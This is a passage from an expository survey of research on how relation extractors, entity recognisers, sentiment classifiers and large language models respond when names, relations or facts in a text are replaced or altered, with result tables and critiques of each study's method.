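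Modarressi and colleagues trained a RoBERTa model on the original articles, on edited ones, or on both. They measured its F1 score on original test articles and its pairwise consistency, the share of correctly extracted triples that it also extracted after the replacement. Each figure is the median of five training runs, in percent.

| Training articles | F1 on original articles | Pairwise consistency |
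|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.0 | 68.6 |
| Edited | 72.4 | 89.5 |
| Both | 76.3 | 88.3 |

### How much of the loss is entity bias

Modarressi and colleagues conclude from the 68.6% that more than 30% of the model's correct output was based on entity and factual biases. This counts every missed triple as bias, but some of the edited articles no longer state the triple clearly. In the sample the researchers checked, 45 of 50 edited triples were plausible. If that sample is typical and the model rightly left out the implausible 10%, it found 68.6 of every 90 valid triples and missed 24%.

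Five of the 50 sampled triples were invalid, but a sample that small can't give a precise estimate of the share of invalid triples. The true share could reasonably be between 3% and 22%, which would put the model's miss rate on valid triples between 12% and 29%. The model trained on edited articles scored 89.5%, about as high as possible if 10% of the triples are invalid and it omits them. It could also have learned to extract some invalid triples, since its training articles came from the same procedure.

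One of the paper's examples of a missed triple shows how hard it can be to tell whether an edit is valid. An article about a railway station in "Watts, Los Angeles, California" mentions a fire along 103rd Street in Watts, and the model correctly placed the street in California. In the edited article, the station is in "Alabama, Los Angeles, Costa Mesa", and the riots of 1965 have become "the 1965 French Revolution". The expected answer is that 103rd Street is in Costa Mesa. A reader going only by the order of the place names would agree, but one who knows that Costa Mesa is a city might reasonably hesitate.

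Strange passages like this could confuse a model that has no entity bias. The experiment had no rewording control, so it can't separate the effect of the new names from a general sensitivity to altered text. The model improved by about 20 points after training on edited articles, which shows that it could learn to find many of the missed triples. But that training may have taught it to ignore the names, to tolerate odd text, or both. The result is good evidence that changing the names disrupts extraction, but 30% is probably too high an estimate of the bias.

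### Unfamiliar names and missed relations

In *On the Robustness of Document-Level Relation Extraction Models to Entity Name Variations*, Meng, Hu and colleagues (2024) linked each entity in the Re-DocRED test articles to its Wikidata entry and replaced it with another of the same narrow type, such as one boy band with another. The new entity needed at least as many alternative names as the article used for the old one. In an article that used both "Sony Music" and "Sony", for example, these became "Matador Records" and "Matador". They also changed numbers and dates.

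The best extractor's F1 score fell from 79.3% to 57.0% when the entity names changed. For a smaller model based on BERT, precision, the share of reported triples that are correct, fell only from 84.6% to 81.5%, but recall, the share of true triples that the model finds, fell from 65.5% to 37.3%. The smaller model's score therefore fell mostly because it missed more relations, rather than because it reported more false ones. In four of the six LUKE errors that Wang and colleagues print, LUKE also output "no relation" for a sentence that states one.

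This pattern suggests that familiar names often make a model more confident in what the text says. Without familiar names, the evidence from the text may be too weak for the model to report a relation. Meng and colleagues found larger losses where the textual evidence was harder to use. The BERT-based model's F1 score fell from 76.4% to 59.9% for pairs of entities that occur in the same sentence, and from 71.6% to 42.5% for pairs that never do.

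The new names were also much more obscure. The median original entity had 81 relations in Wikidata, and the median replacement had 13. The share of names that also occurred in the training articles fell from 27% to 7%. The models could therefore rely less on both general knowledge about the entities and associations learned from the training set, and the experiment doesn't show which mattered more. Replacing familiar names with equally familiar ones would help separate the two.

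### Large language models as extractors

Meng and colleagues also tested GPT-4 Turbo, with three example articles in its prompt and no training on the dataset. Its F1 score fell from 32.4% to 23.1% when the names changed, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell from 16.0% to 13.0%. GPT-4 Turbo lost 29% of its score, compared with 21% to 31% for the specially trained extractors.

GPT-4 Turbo saw only three examples, so it can't have learned many associations between names and relations from the dataset. Its drop in performance more likely reflects what it had learned beforehand. The original articles come from Wikipedia, which was probably in its training data, so it may have recalled some of the facts instead of extracting them from the text. It could not have recalled the changed facts in the edited articles.

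These models date from early 2024 and did poorly even on the original articles, so the results are a weak guide to current systems. Newer results from question answering suggest smaller effects. In *MemoReason* (2026), replacing only the names lowered OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's accuracy by 3.8 percentage points on questions whose answers stayed the same.

### Finding the names in the first place

TACRED and Re-DocRED mark the entities in advance, but in practice an extractor often has to find them itself. If it fails to recognise a name, it will miss every relation involving that entity. Agarwal, Wallace and colleagues (2020), in *Entity-Switched Datasets*, tested this step by replacing the names of people in a set of English news stories with typical names from the world's 15 most populous countries, using 20 names from each.

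BERT's F1 score for recognising people was 98.2% on the original stories. It rose to 99.1% with common American names and fell to 89.8% with Vietnamese ones. The loss was mostly in recall, which was 84.2%, while precision stayed at 98.0%. F1 also fell, to 92.3%, with a group of American names that included place names and ordinary words, such as "Madison" and "Brown", so BERT's difficulty was not limited to foreign names.

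An older neural network mislabelled some names whose type was clear from the surrounding words. It correctly labelled "Gazzetta dello Sport" as an organisation in a sentence that introduces it as an Italian newspaper. When the Vietnamese newspaper "Tien Phong" replaced it, the network labelled the new name as a person, even though the word "newspaper" came immediately before it.

Whether large language models still depend on familiar names is less clear. Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, conclude that the models' ability to recognise names doesn't come merely from memorised pairs of names and labels. They tested this by replacing labels such as "person" with arbitrary symbols and giving the models a few examples in the prompt. The test shows that models can adapt to new labels, but a model that has learned that a particular name belongs to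 a person can still use this knowledge when the label for people is "A". A separate test that changes the names would be needed to show whether models depend on familiar ones.

Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, varied the names in short texts and asked 12 language models to find the personal information. They collected more than 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, disease, mineral or bacterium, such as "Albanir", a rare Brazilian name that resembles "Albania". Recall for these names was 20% to 40% lower than for popular American first names, and even the strongest models missed up to 20% of them on average. Newer models generally had better recall.

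The texts were deliberately ambiguous, so the name in each could refer to a person or a thing. In one, someone finds "traces of Adomite" at a work site, and the next sentence says the culprit had probably been there for a few days. Adomite is a real surname, but a reader could take it for a mineral. Errors on such texts show that recognition depends on what a name looks like, but not that a model would ignore clear evidence in the surrounding words, as the older network did with the newspaper.

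## When the relation changes, or the pair it connects

A test can also keep the names and change what the text states about them, the reverse of entity replacement. For example, "sued" can replace "acquired" in the sentence about Facebook and Instagram. An extractor that relies only on the names won't change its answer.

If a sentence contains more than two entities, researchers can also keep the sentence and change the pair they ask about. *Exposing Shallow Heuristics of Relation Extraction Models with Challenge Data* (Rosenman, Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the example "Ed was born in 1561, the son of John, a carpenter". The relation between Ed and 1561 is "date of birth", but the correct answer for John and 1561 is "no relation". Because the words stay the same, rewording can't explain a wrong answer to the new question.

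### Any pair of the right type

Rosenman and colleagues suspected that extractors use a shortcut that ignores which entities a relation connects. For a sentence *s*, a relation *r* and two entities *e*₁ and *e*₂, the shortcut is to report *r* whenever

mentions(*s*, *r*) and fits(type(*e*₁), type(*e*₂), *r*).

Here "mentions" means that the sentence states *r* about some pair of entities, and "fits" means that *e*₁ and *e*₂ have the types that *r* requires, such as a person and a date. The shortcut gives the right answer for Ed and 1561, but it also gives 1561 as John's date of birth.

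An extractor may sometimes predict a relation from the entity types alone. TACRED has only one relation between a person and a religion. The researchers ran a RoBERTa extractor on 21,284 Wikipedia sentences that name a person and a religion, and it predicted that relation in 38% of them. They inspected 100 of these predictions, and 42 were wrong.

A model that uses the shortcut can score well on TACRED because of how the dataset's makers chose pairs to label. Most pairs of entities in a text are unrelated, so to avoid wasting effort, the makers favoured pairs that were likely to be related. A sentence about Ed's birth would therefore probably enter the dataset with Ed and 1561 marked, and seldom with John and 1561. Most "no relation" examples come from sentences that don't state any of TACRED's relations. Only 3.46% of the sentences have pairs with different labels, so a model that never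 checks which pair a relation connects makes few errors in training. Such sentences are also scarce in the test set, so the model still scores well there.

### A challenge set made from real sentences

To find sentences where the shortcut fails, Rosenman and colleagues trained an extractor on TACRED and ran it on more than 10 million Wikipedia sentences. The extractor used SpanBERT, a variant of BERT trained to predict whole phrases. They looked for sentences where it had assigned the same relation to at least two pairs, since at least one of those answers was probably wrong. They drew 100 such sentences for each of 30 relations, and two of the researchers judged whether the relation held for each pair.

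The resulting set, CRE, has 3,000 sentences with 4,819 related and 6,025 unrelated pairs. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of four classifiers trained on TACRED and three models trained to answer questions about a passage. KnowBERT and ALBERT are both variants of BERT, and KnowBERT adds information from knowledge bases.

| Model | Related pairs | Unrelated pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
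| SpanBERT, classifier | 89.7 | 42.5 | 63.5 |
| BERT, classifier | 70.0 | 64.8 | 67.1 |
| KnowBERT, classifier | 84.2 | 62.9 | 72.4 |
| RoBERTa, classifier | 82.9 | 65.3 | 73.1 |
| SpanBERT, question answering | 71.5 | 78.7 | 75.5 |
| BERT, question answering | 62.9 | 70.9 | 67.4 |
| ALBERT, question answering | 71.5 | 78.8 | 75.3 |

The SpanBERT classifier did worse than chance on unrelated pairs, but the researchers had chosen the sentences because this model gave suspicious answers to them. They did not use the other three classifiers to choose sentences, and those classifiers still accepted more than a third of the unrelated pairs. BERT did only five points better on related pairs than on unrelated ones, so its errors are weaker evidence of the shortcut.

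### Questions and harder examples as remedies

The question-answering models had to find an entity instead of choosing a label. To test whether Mark founded FB, for example, the researchers asked "Who founded FB?" and "What did Mark found?" and accepted the relation if either answer was right. With SpanBERT, this raised accuracy on unrelated pairs by 36 points and lowered it on related pairs by 18. With BERT, the gain and the loss were nearly equal, so the model may simply have become more reluctant to report a relation. All three question-answering models also had lower F1 scores on TACRED itself, between 52% and 61%, compared with 67% to 72% for the classifiers.

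These models had learned from general questions, not from TACRED. Cohen, Rosenman and Goldberg (2020), in *Supervised Relation Classification as Two-way Span-Prediction*, converted TACRED's training examples into pairs of questions and trained BERT on those. Its accuracy on CRE was 72.5% on related pairs and 75.0% on unrelated ones, both higher than the BERT classifier's. Some of the gain may come from model size, because they used the large version of BERT and the classifier appears to have used the smaller one. The wording of the questions also mattered, since overall accuracy fell to 66.4%, slightly below the classifier's, when an arbitrary symbol for each relation replaced the question. The method is also slower, because the model has to process the sentence twice for every relation that fits the pair.

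Rosenman and colleagues also added half of CRE to the TACRED training data and tested on the other half. Accuracy on unrelated pairs rose from 41.6% to 83.4% for SpanBERT, from 68.0% to 82.6% for RoBERTa and from 63.7% to 72.7% for BERT. Accuracy on related pairs never fell by more than four points, and for BERT it rose by 18. Scores on TACRED barely changed. Both halves of CRE were selected the same way, so the gain on other difficult sentences could be smaller. For future datasets, the researchers recommend that annotators who label one pair in a sentence also label every other pair of the same types.

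### Unrelated pairs in newer datasets and models

Datasets still lacked such examples in 2025, when Arzt, Hanbury and colleagues compared three datasets of biographical relations in *Relation Extraction or Pattern Matching?* They called for harder negative examples, such as sentences that contain "born" or "died" but don't connect the marked pair. They also found labels that reward a model for relying on names. In a dataset drawn from the New York Times, sentences were labelled automatically with facts from a database, and one saying that Henryk Tomaszewski died at his home in Warsaw is labelled "place of birth". A model can only learn to give that answer by ignoring what the sentence says.

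General-purpose language models also report relations between unrelated entities. In *Hallucination-Resistant Relation Extraction via Dependency-Aware Sentence Simplification and Two-tiered Hierarchical Refinement*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct pairs of terms from scientific abstracts, with "no relation" as a permitted answer. The model assigned a relation to 1,430 of the 1,475 unrelated pairs (97%) and chose the right relation for only 38.5% of the related pairs. Its errors on unrelated pairs don't show that it used the shortcut, because a model that almost never answers "no relation" fails on such pairs whatever else is in the sentence.

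A single error in *Meta In-Context Learning Makes Large Language Models Better* (2024) fits the shortcut more closely. The extractor had to find the relation between "Anaconda", a song by Nicki Minaj, and *The Pinkprint*, the album it appears on. It answered "publisher", which according to the paper is the correct relation between "Anaconda" and Minaj.

Yang, Feng and colleagues propose a remedy that removes much of the text that could mislead a model. A parser finds the shortest grammatical path between the two entities, and a language model shortens the sentence to what that path needs. For "methodology" and "accuracy", a long sentence about a term aggregation system becomes "This paper proposes a new methodology to improve accuracy". The full method also includes reinforcement learning and a final check of all the answers for a sentence. Across eight datasets, the full method reported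 a relation for 7.9% of unrelated pairs on average. Its average F1 score was higher than that of earlier methods, so it didn't achieve that rate merely by answering "no relation" more often.

### Deleting the words that state the relation

Another way to change the correct answer is to delete the statement of the relation. Li, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *On Robustness and Bias Analysis of BERT-based Relation Extraction*, did this automatically in four steps:

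1. Train BERT on TACRED.
2. Estimate how much each word in a sentence contributed to BERT's answer, using a method known as integrated gradients.
3. Replace the one or two most influential words with a meaningless placeholder, and set the correct answer to "no relation".
4. Test BERT on the masked sentences, then add masked training sentences to its training data and test it again.

In one example, masking "lived in" in the sentence "Hanks lived in the New York City" means it no longer states where he lived. BERT's F1 score, counting "no relation" as a label, was 87.7% on the original sentences, 32.6% with one word masked, and 45.1% with two words masked. Training on masked sentences raised the scores on masked sentences to 89.0% and 95.0%, while the score on the originals fell by less than a point.

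But masking those words doesn't always remove the relation. The method masks the words that influenced BERT, which aren't necessarily the words that state the relation. If BERT relied on a spurious cue, the masked sentence still states the relation and "no relation" is the wrong label. The labels are therefore least reliable for models that rely on spurious cues, which are the models that most need testing. Even when the method masks words that state the relation, the sentence may state it again elsewhere or leave enough context for a reader to infer it. Li and colleagues checked a sample of their other edited sentences by hand, but they describe no such check for the masked ones.

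It is also unclear which sentences the scores cover. There are 15,509 masked sentences, the size of TACRED's entire test set, and most of that set had the label "no relation" before masking. On the full set, a model that kept all its original answers would score far above 33%.

BERT may have improved after training simply by learning to answer "no relation" whenever it saw a placeholder, rather than by reading the sentences better. Every masked sentence in the new training data had that label. BERT's 95.0% on masked sentences, higher than its score on ordinary ones, is consistent with this explanation. A good control would mask an irrelevant word and check that the model still reports the relation.

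*Did the Models Understand Documents?* (Chen, Chen and Zhou, 2023) avoided the labelling problem by having people mark the words that supported each relation in about 700 Wikipedia articles. Another annotator then checked that nobody could infer the relation once those words were hidden. Six extractors still gave between 79% and 89% of their original relations when tested on the masked articles.

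They also replaced one supporting word with its antonym, or added "not" after a form of "be". The extractors kept 90% to 95% of their answers after these changes, compared with 93% to 99% after a replacement with a synonym, which should change nothing. Each extractor changed its answer only three to seven percentage points more often when the meaning was reversed than when it stayed the same. The two tests used different sets of relations, so this comparison is only a rough version of the paraphrase baseline. An antonym also doesn't cancel every relation, so the masking result is stronger evidence of under-reaction.

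### Sentiment about one target

Classifiers face the same problem when a text expresses opinions about several things. In "the burgers are tasty but the fries are soggy", the label is positive for the burgers and negative for the fries. If the target is the burgers, changing "tasty" to "terrible" should change the label, but changing "soggy" to "crispy" should not.

Ordinary test sets seldom reveal whether a model connects an opinion to its target. Xing, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Tasty Burgers, Soggy Fries*, found that in about 80% of the examples in a standard set of restaurant reviews, all the opinions in the sentence had the same sentiment. They built a harder test, ARTS, with three kinds of edit. For "Tasty burgers, and crispy fries", with burgers as the target, these are:

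| Edit | Edited sentence | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the opinion of the target | Terrible burgers, but crispy fries | negative |
| Reverse the other opinions | Tasty burgers, but soggy fries | positive |
| Add opposite opinions of other things | Tasty burgers, crispy fries, but poorest service ever! | positive |

A program made the edits, and human judges corrected the roughly 5% to 8% that were unnatural or had the wrong sentiment. The ARTS score is contrast consistency, calculated over each original and its variants. The table gives percentage results for four of the nine models on restaurant reviews. The last column gives the score after training on examples edited by the same program.

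| Model | Original accuracy | ARTS score | ARTS score after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, not told the target | 80.6 | 10.9 | 45.8 |
| Small recurrent network with attention | 76.0 | 14.6 | 48.7 |
| BERT | 83.0 | 54.8 | 74.8 |
| BERT with extra training on reviews | 86.7 | 59.3 | 74.6 |

A version of BERT whose input didn't specify which item to judge came within three points of ordinary BERT on the original test. On ARTS, the gap was 44 points. Part of every model's drop on ARTS comes from the scoring, which counts an example as wrong if the model makes an error on any variant of it. On single edits, the best model's accuracy fell most, from 92.2% to 72.8%, when the edit changed the opinion about the item being judged.

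Xing and colleagues conclude that training on edited examples improves robustness, but this training also raised the score of the model without the target by 35 points. That model can't have learned to connect opinions to a target it never received. It probably learned how the program builds its edits, for instance that opinions added at the end of a sentence don't affect the label. The other models could have learned the same thing, so their gains may overstate how much better they became at finding the right opinion.

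### Editing one opinion and keeping the others

More recent research makes the requirement part of the definition of a valid edit. Rafiuddin, Pavuluri and Sen (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, write *f*(*x*, *a*) for the sentiment that a classifier assigns to target *a* in sentence *x*. An edited sentence *x*′ has to satisfy

*f*(*x*′, *a*\*) ≠ *y*\* and *f*(*x*′, *aⱼ*) = *yⱼ* for every other target *aⱼ*,

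where *a*\* is the target whose sentiment should change, and *y*\* and *yⱼ* are the original labels. The edit must also be small, fluent and free of contradictions. "The battery lasts all day, but the screen is dull" can become "The battery drains quickly, but the screen is dull". Changing "nice and smooth" to "poor and smooth" fails because it leaves praise and criticism of the same trackpad.

Their system finds the words that express an opinion about the target, rewrites them, repairs the grammar and discards edits that fail its checks. The target's sentiment changed as intended in 92.4% of the edits it kept, and the sentiments toward other targets stayed the same in 91.1%. When the researchers removed the check on the other targets, the rate of intended changes rose to 94.1%, but the rate at which other sentiments stayed the same fell to 69.6%. A system that selects edits only for changing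 the intended label will therefore often change other labels.

The researchers then tested four classifiers on the edits. The best, a model from the DeBERTa family, had an accuracy of 87.2% on the original sentences. It changed its answer for the edited target in 72.1% of cases and kept its answers for the other targets in 83.5%. All four models under-reacted more often than they over-reacted. Automatic classifiers judged the edits, so some labels may be wrong, but if the 92.4% figure is accurate, bad edits can explain only a minority of the missed changes.

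Training on the new edits raised accuracy on edited pairs from 62.8% to 74.6% and ordinary accuracy from 87.2% to 88.4%. When a language model made the edits from a plain instruction, without the checks, accuracy on edited pairs rose only to 68.7%. Methods that generate relation-changing examples for training extractors need similar checks, because an edit can also change the relations of other pairs in the sentence.

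### Why a model must pass both tests

A model can pass one test and fail another, as the sentence about Ed shows. The table lists the answers that different strategies produce, starting from the pair Ed and 1561.

| Strategy | Rename Ed | Change "was born" to "died" | Ask about John instead of Ed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | date of birth | date of death | no relation |
| Use only the names | may change | date of birth | depends on the names |
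| Find a mentioned relation that fits the types | date of birth | date of death | date of birth |
| Always answer "no relation" | no relation | no relation | no relation |

The shortcut that Rosenman and colleagues describe fails only when the sentence states the relation about a pair other than the one the model is asked about. Renaming an entity can't expose the shortcut, because a new name of the same type changes neither the relation in the sentence nor the entity types, so the output stays the same. Changing the verb doesn't expose it either, because a model using the shortcut still detects the new relation.

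An extractor that receives "person" and "date" in place of the two entities passes entity replacement automatically, because its input doesn't change. When the question is about John, Ed's father, the extractor receives "Ed was born in [date], the son of [person]" and can still wrongly return "date of birth". Hiding the names removes one source of error, but it doesn't make the extractor check who was born.

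Testing only unrelated pairs is not enough, because a model can answer "no relation" by default. *Pointing out the Shortcomings of Relation Extraction Models with Semantically Motivated Adversarials* (2024) found that extractors tended to default to this answer when familiar entities were replaced with unfamiliar ones. A better test would include a related and an unrelated pair from the same sentence and give credit only if the model answers correctly for both. CRE can already be used this way for the 57% of its sentences that contain both kinds of pair.

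## Large language models reading altered documents

A language model can sometimes answer a question about a document from its parametric knowledge, the facts it stored during training, without using the document. Editing the document to contradict those facts can reveal this. Suppose an edited passage says that the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917, and the question is whom the United States fought in the First World War. The passage supports "Taiwan", but the model's parametric knowledge supports "Germany". Researchers call this disagreement a knowledge conflict.

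Entity replacement often creates such conflicts as a side effect. In CovEReD, for example, a replacement attributed *London Calling*, an album by the Clash, to Marilyn Manson. In other tests, researchers create the conflicts deliberately to find out which source a model uses.

### Replacing the answer in a passage

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, produced the passage about Taiwan with an automatic procedure. It starts from a question *q*, its answer *a* and a passage *c* that contains the answer:

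1. Keep the question if its answer is a person, date, number, organisation or place.
2. Draw another answer *a*′ of the same type from the same dataset.
3. Replace *a* with *a*′ everywhere in the passage, which gives *c*′, and make *a*′ the correct answer.

This is a label-changing edit. Like pairwise consistency, the score covers only questions that the model answered correctly from the original passage. Let *p*ₒ be the share of these for which the model still gives the original answer after the edit, and *p*ₛ the share for which it gives the substitute. The memorisation ratio is

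*M* = *p*ₒ / (*p*ₒ + *p*ₛ).

The researchers trained T5, a model that writes its answers as text, on Natural Questions, a large question-answering dataset, with one retrieved passage per question. On edited versions of its training questions, T5 had a memorisation ratio of 29.5%.

The ratio leaves out answers that match neither the original nor the substitute, and T5 gave many of these. It seldom gave the substitute more than half the time, and it gave the original up to 20% of the time. If it gave the substitute 50% of the time and the original 20%, the ratio would be 29%, although the model would be wrong on half of the edited passages. In a sample of 40 answers that matched neither, nearly half appeared nowhere in the passage. For example, one edited passage said that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", and T5 answered "the oiled bird". Bad edits explain some of the failures. When the researchers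 answered a sample of the questions themselves, they found the expected answer in 82% of the edited passages and 91% of the originals.

Larger models relied more on memory. On questions similar to the training questions, the ratio rose from below 15% for a version of T5 with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion. The ratio also rose when the passages used in training were less relevant, probably because a model learns to disregard text that often lacks the answer. For new questions whose answers didn't occur in the training set, T5's ratio was only 1.5%, so most of the answers it recalled seem to come from its question-answering training rather than its earlier training on general text. When Longpre and colleagues added edited passages to the training data, the ratio fell to 2.6% or less on all four of their test sets.

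A model can also receive several passages that disagree with one another. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) altered every passage and still found a memorisation ratio of 2% to 15%. When it altered only some passages, the model favoured the original answer.

### Documents with invented names and numbers

These models are small by current standards, and a passage with one false name still contains many clues to the real event. *MemoReason*, a benchmark from September 2026, removes most of those clues by replacing a document's names, numbers and dates. It uses the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on well-known subjects, such as the Apollo programme and Toyota, with 12 questions about each. Every introduction has ten fictitious versions, so the 1,200 original questions have 12,000 counterparts.

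Random replacements would often produce nonsense, so each document has its own rules. If a report mentions 14 casualties, of whom 9 were injured and 5 died, the new numbers must also add up. Events must stay in the same order, and new numbers must fall within a set range of the old ones, which prevents impossible values such as an age of 800. A language model invented pronounceable names, and the researchers checked that these did not already exist. They also toned down descriptions such as "the greatest sprinter", which would identify the real person even under a new name. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the questions, answers and rules. Fifteen people then spent about 200 hours correcting the drafts and changed almost half of the question-answer pairs.

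The questions cover four tasks: finding a stated fact, doing arithmetic, reasoning about dates, and making other inferences. For each task, every document has one question whose answer changes with the replacements, one whose answer stays the same, and one that the document doesn't answer. The correct response to the third is that the answer cannot be determined. The models were instructed to use only the document.

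The table gives accuracy and pairwise consistency over all the questions, in percent.

| Model | Original documents | Fictitious documents | Gap in points | Pairwise consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.67 | 92.30 | 3.37 | 94.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.67 | 90.28 | 3.38 | 93.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.75 | 88.80 | 2.95 | 94.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.75 | 87.65 | 3.10 | 92.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 89.08 | 86.34 | 2.74 | 93.8 |
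| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 87.25 | 85.91 | 1.34 | 94.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 78.25 | 76.88 | 1.37 | 91.2 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.92 | 75.61 | 5.31 | 83.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 69.25 | 66.42 | 2.83 | 84.5 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest on both versions, but its error rate still rose by more than three quarters, from 4.3% to 7.7%. Developers have since released stronger models, so these scores don't show the best that current systems can do.

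Some of the lost answers reflect ordinary instability, since replacement also turned some wrong answers into right ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 5.5% of the questions it answered correctly in the original wrong in a fictitious version, and 2.1% of those it answered correctly in a fictitious version wrong in the original. The difference between these rates is better evidence of a familiarity effect than the 5.5% alone.

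Accuracy fell mainly on questions whose answers changed. When these questions required reasoning, all nine models scored 6.5 to 8.1 points lower with the fictitious documents. On reasoning questions whose answers stayed the same, results ranged from a loss of 6.0 points to a gain of 1.5, and only three models had a statistically significant loss. Accuracy on questions without an answer in the document showed no consistent pattern.

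### Most errors are not remembered facts

One explanation for the gap is that models recite memorized facts about the real subject instead of reasoning. If so, their wrong answers about a fictitious document should match the correct answers about the original. One question is how many years passed between the liberation of "Velanthor" in 1938 and the formation of its present system of government in 1949. The correct answer is 11. The original passage is evidently about France, which was liberated in 1944 and began its Fifth Republic in 1958, so a model reciting memorized facts would answer 14. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct answered 9, which is wrong for both countries.

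In *MemoReason*, when models failed on reasoning questions whose answers had changed, they gave the original answer between 1.0% and 3.2% of the time on average. Unfamiliar names and numbers therefore lower performance even when the model isn't simply repeating the remembered fact.

The rate is an average over all questions, and a question counts as zero if the model never got it wrong. Recited answers can therefore make up a larger share of a model's errors than the rate suggests, especially for strong models, which make few errors. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the average was 2.0% over 300 questions with ten versions each. That allows at most about 60 recited answers among its 325 errors, or 19%. The same calculation gives a maximum below 19% for each of the other eight models, so recitation is a minor cause of the errors even at these maximums.

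Invented names might also fail to trigger recall. To check this, the researchers kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates. The rate stayed between 2.0% and 3.2% for the four models they tested.

It is unclear why familiarity helps. For OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose training data are open to inspection, the researchers found no clear relationship between how common a document's names were and the size of the gap. If repeated exposure to a name were the main reason, documents with more common names should show larger gaps. Invented names are also unusual strings of letters, and the benchmark has no rewording control to separate the effect of unusual spelling from the loss of useful knowledge.

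### Partly altered documents and longer reasoning

A fully fictitious document seldom contradicts anything a model has stored, because the model has no facts about an invented name such as Velanthor. A partly altered document can keep the name "France" but change the date of its liberation, which conflicts with what the model has stored. If conflict adds to the difficulty, accuracy should be lowest somewhere between the original and the fully fictitious version.

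In *MemoReason*, most of the measured loss in accuracy comes from unfamiliar entities, and there is only weak evidence that conflict with what a model already knows adds to it. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 95.67% on the original documents to 91.88% when 80% of the entities were replaced, then rose to 92.30% when all of them were. Six of the seven models tested scored lowest at 50% or 80% replacement and recovered by 0.4 to 0.9 points at full replacement. The seventh barely changed. The researchers note that recoveries this small don't establish statistical significance.

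More reasoning raised accuracy but did not close the gap. GPT-OSS-20B has three settings for how much it reasons before it answers:

| Reasoning effort | Original documents (%) | Fictitious documents (%) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90.75 | 87.65 | 3.10 |
| Medium | 94.25 | 89.90 | 4.35 |
| High | 92.67 | 88.31 | 4.36 |

Each of the three gaps is statistically significant, but the differences between them could be due to chance. OLMo-3-7B-Think, which writes out its reasoning, beat OLMo-3-7B-Instruct by 15.0 points on reasoning questions about the originals and by 12.6 points on the fictitious versions. Reasoning again helped at least as much with familiar material as with fictitious material.

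### Questions that need both the text and memory

Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, using a different kind of question. One of their examples asks which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. To answer "Italy", a model has to set aside the stored fact that Paris is in France while still using the stored fact that the tower is in Paris. Questions that require combining two or more facts are called multi-hop questions.

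In the main experiment with commercial models, each prompt stated that one event causes another and then asked a yes-or-no question about causes. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The table shows the accuracy of GPT-4o and GPT-5 without extra training.

| Statement in the prompt | Question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive rain causes flooding (already known) | Does it cause damage to infrastructure? | 90% or more |
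| Excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables (new) | Does it improve Timmy's health? | 60% to 75% |
| Excessive rain causes deserts to expand (contradicts knowledge) | Does it promote cactus growth? | close to 50% |
| Fatty food causes heart attacks (irrelevant) | Does excessive rain lead to flooding? | high, and nearly perfect for GPT-5 |

Training GPT-4o on 160 examples with written explanations raised its accuracy to about 90% when a statement was new to the model, but helped little when the statement contradicted what the model had already learned.

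Yamin and colleagues conclude that models often rely on their stored facts alone. The accuracy figures don't establish this, since guessing would also give 50%, and the paper describes answers that switched back and forth between the stored and the stated facts. A "no" to the cactus question could also mean that the model rejected the premise rather than failed to reason from it, and the score doesn't separate the two. Yamin and colleagues suggest that training models to stay consistent with known facts contributes to the problem.

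The two studies' results are compatible because the tasks use memory differently. In *MemoReason*, the document contains every fact the model needs, the model is told not to use outside knowledge, and the fully fictitious names don't conflict with anything it has stored. In the multi-hop questions, the model must ignore one stored fact and still retrieve a related one. Extraction resembles the first task, since the triple has to come from the text. The poor results on multi-hop questions are therefore weak evidence about extractors, but they matter for assistants that combine a user's document with general knowledge.

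### Two documents that differ in one invented fact

A test can rule out memory as the source of a correct answer by using values that no model could have stored. Zhong, Wu and colleagues published such a test in *Encode Once, Answer Many* in October 2026. They took a passage, chose a fact in it that answers a question, and made two copies, replacing that fact with a different invented name, number or date in each. They then asked the same question about both copies.

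A model that ignored the passage would give the same answer twice, so it could not be right both times. Sensitivity to wording can't explain two correct answers either, because reacting to strange words wouldn't lead the model to the right invented value.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, gave the correct value 93.8% of the time with the passage in its prompt and 0.4% of the time without it. With the passage, it was right about both copies in 88.6% of pairs, close to the 88.0% expected if its errors were independent. It gave the other copy's value in only 0.2% of its answers. Even a small current model can thus respond to a single changed fact and take its answer from the text.

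Zhong and colleagues also edited passages to contradict facts that the model recalled correctly without any text, such as the location of a famous landmark. The model followed the passage in 84.7% of cases and its memory in 11.9%, a memorisation ratio of 12%. It followed the passage less often than when the values were invented, which suggests that knowing a fact makes the model less likely to accept a contradicting passage, although the two tests used different edits.

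The paper mainly studies a method that converts a document into a small set of additional model weights, so the model can answer later questions without the text in its prompt. Models given documents this way answered correctly about both copies in 56.3% of pairs and relied on memory over the document in 32.4% of conflicts. Putting the text in the prompt overrode stored facts more reliably.

### The two meanings of "counterfactual robustness"

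These tests count "Taiwan" as the right answer, which suits an extractor, because somebody cataloguing the claims in a set of news articles needs the false ones too. But a person who asks an assistant whom the United States fought wants the truth, and an assistant that repeats an altered document misleads them.

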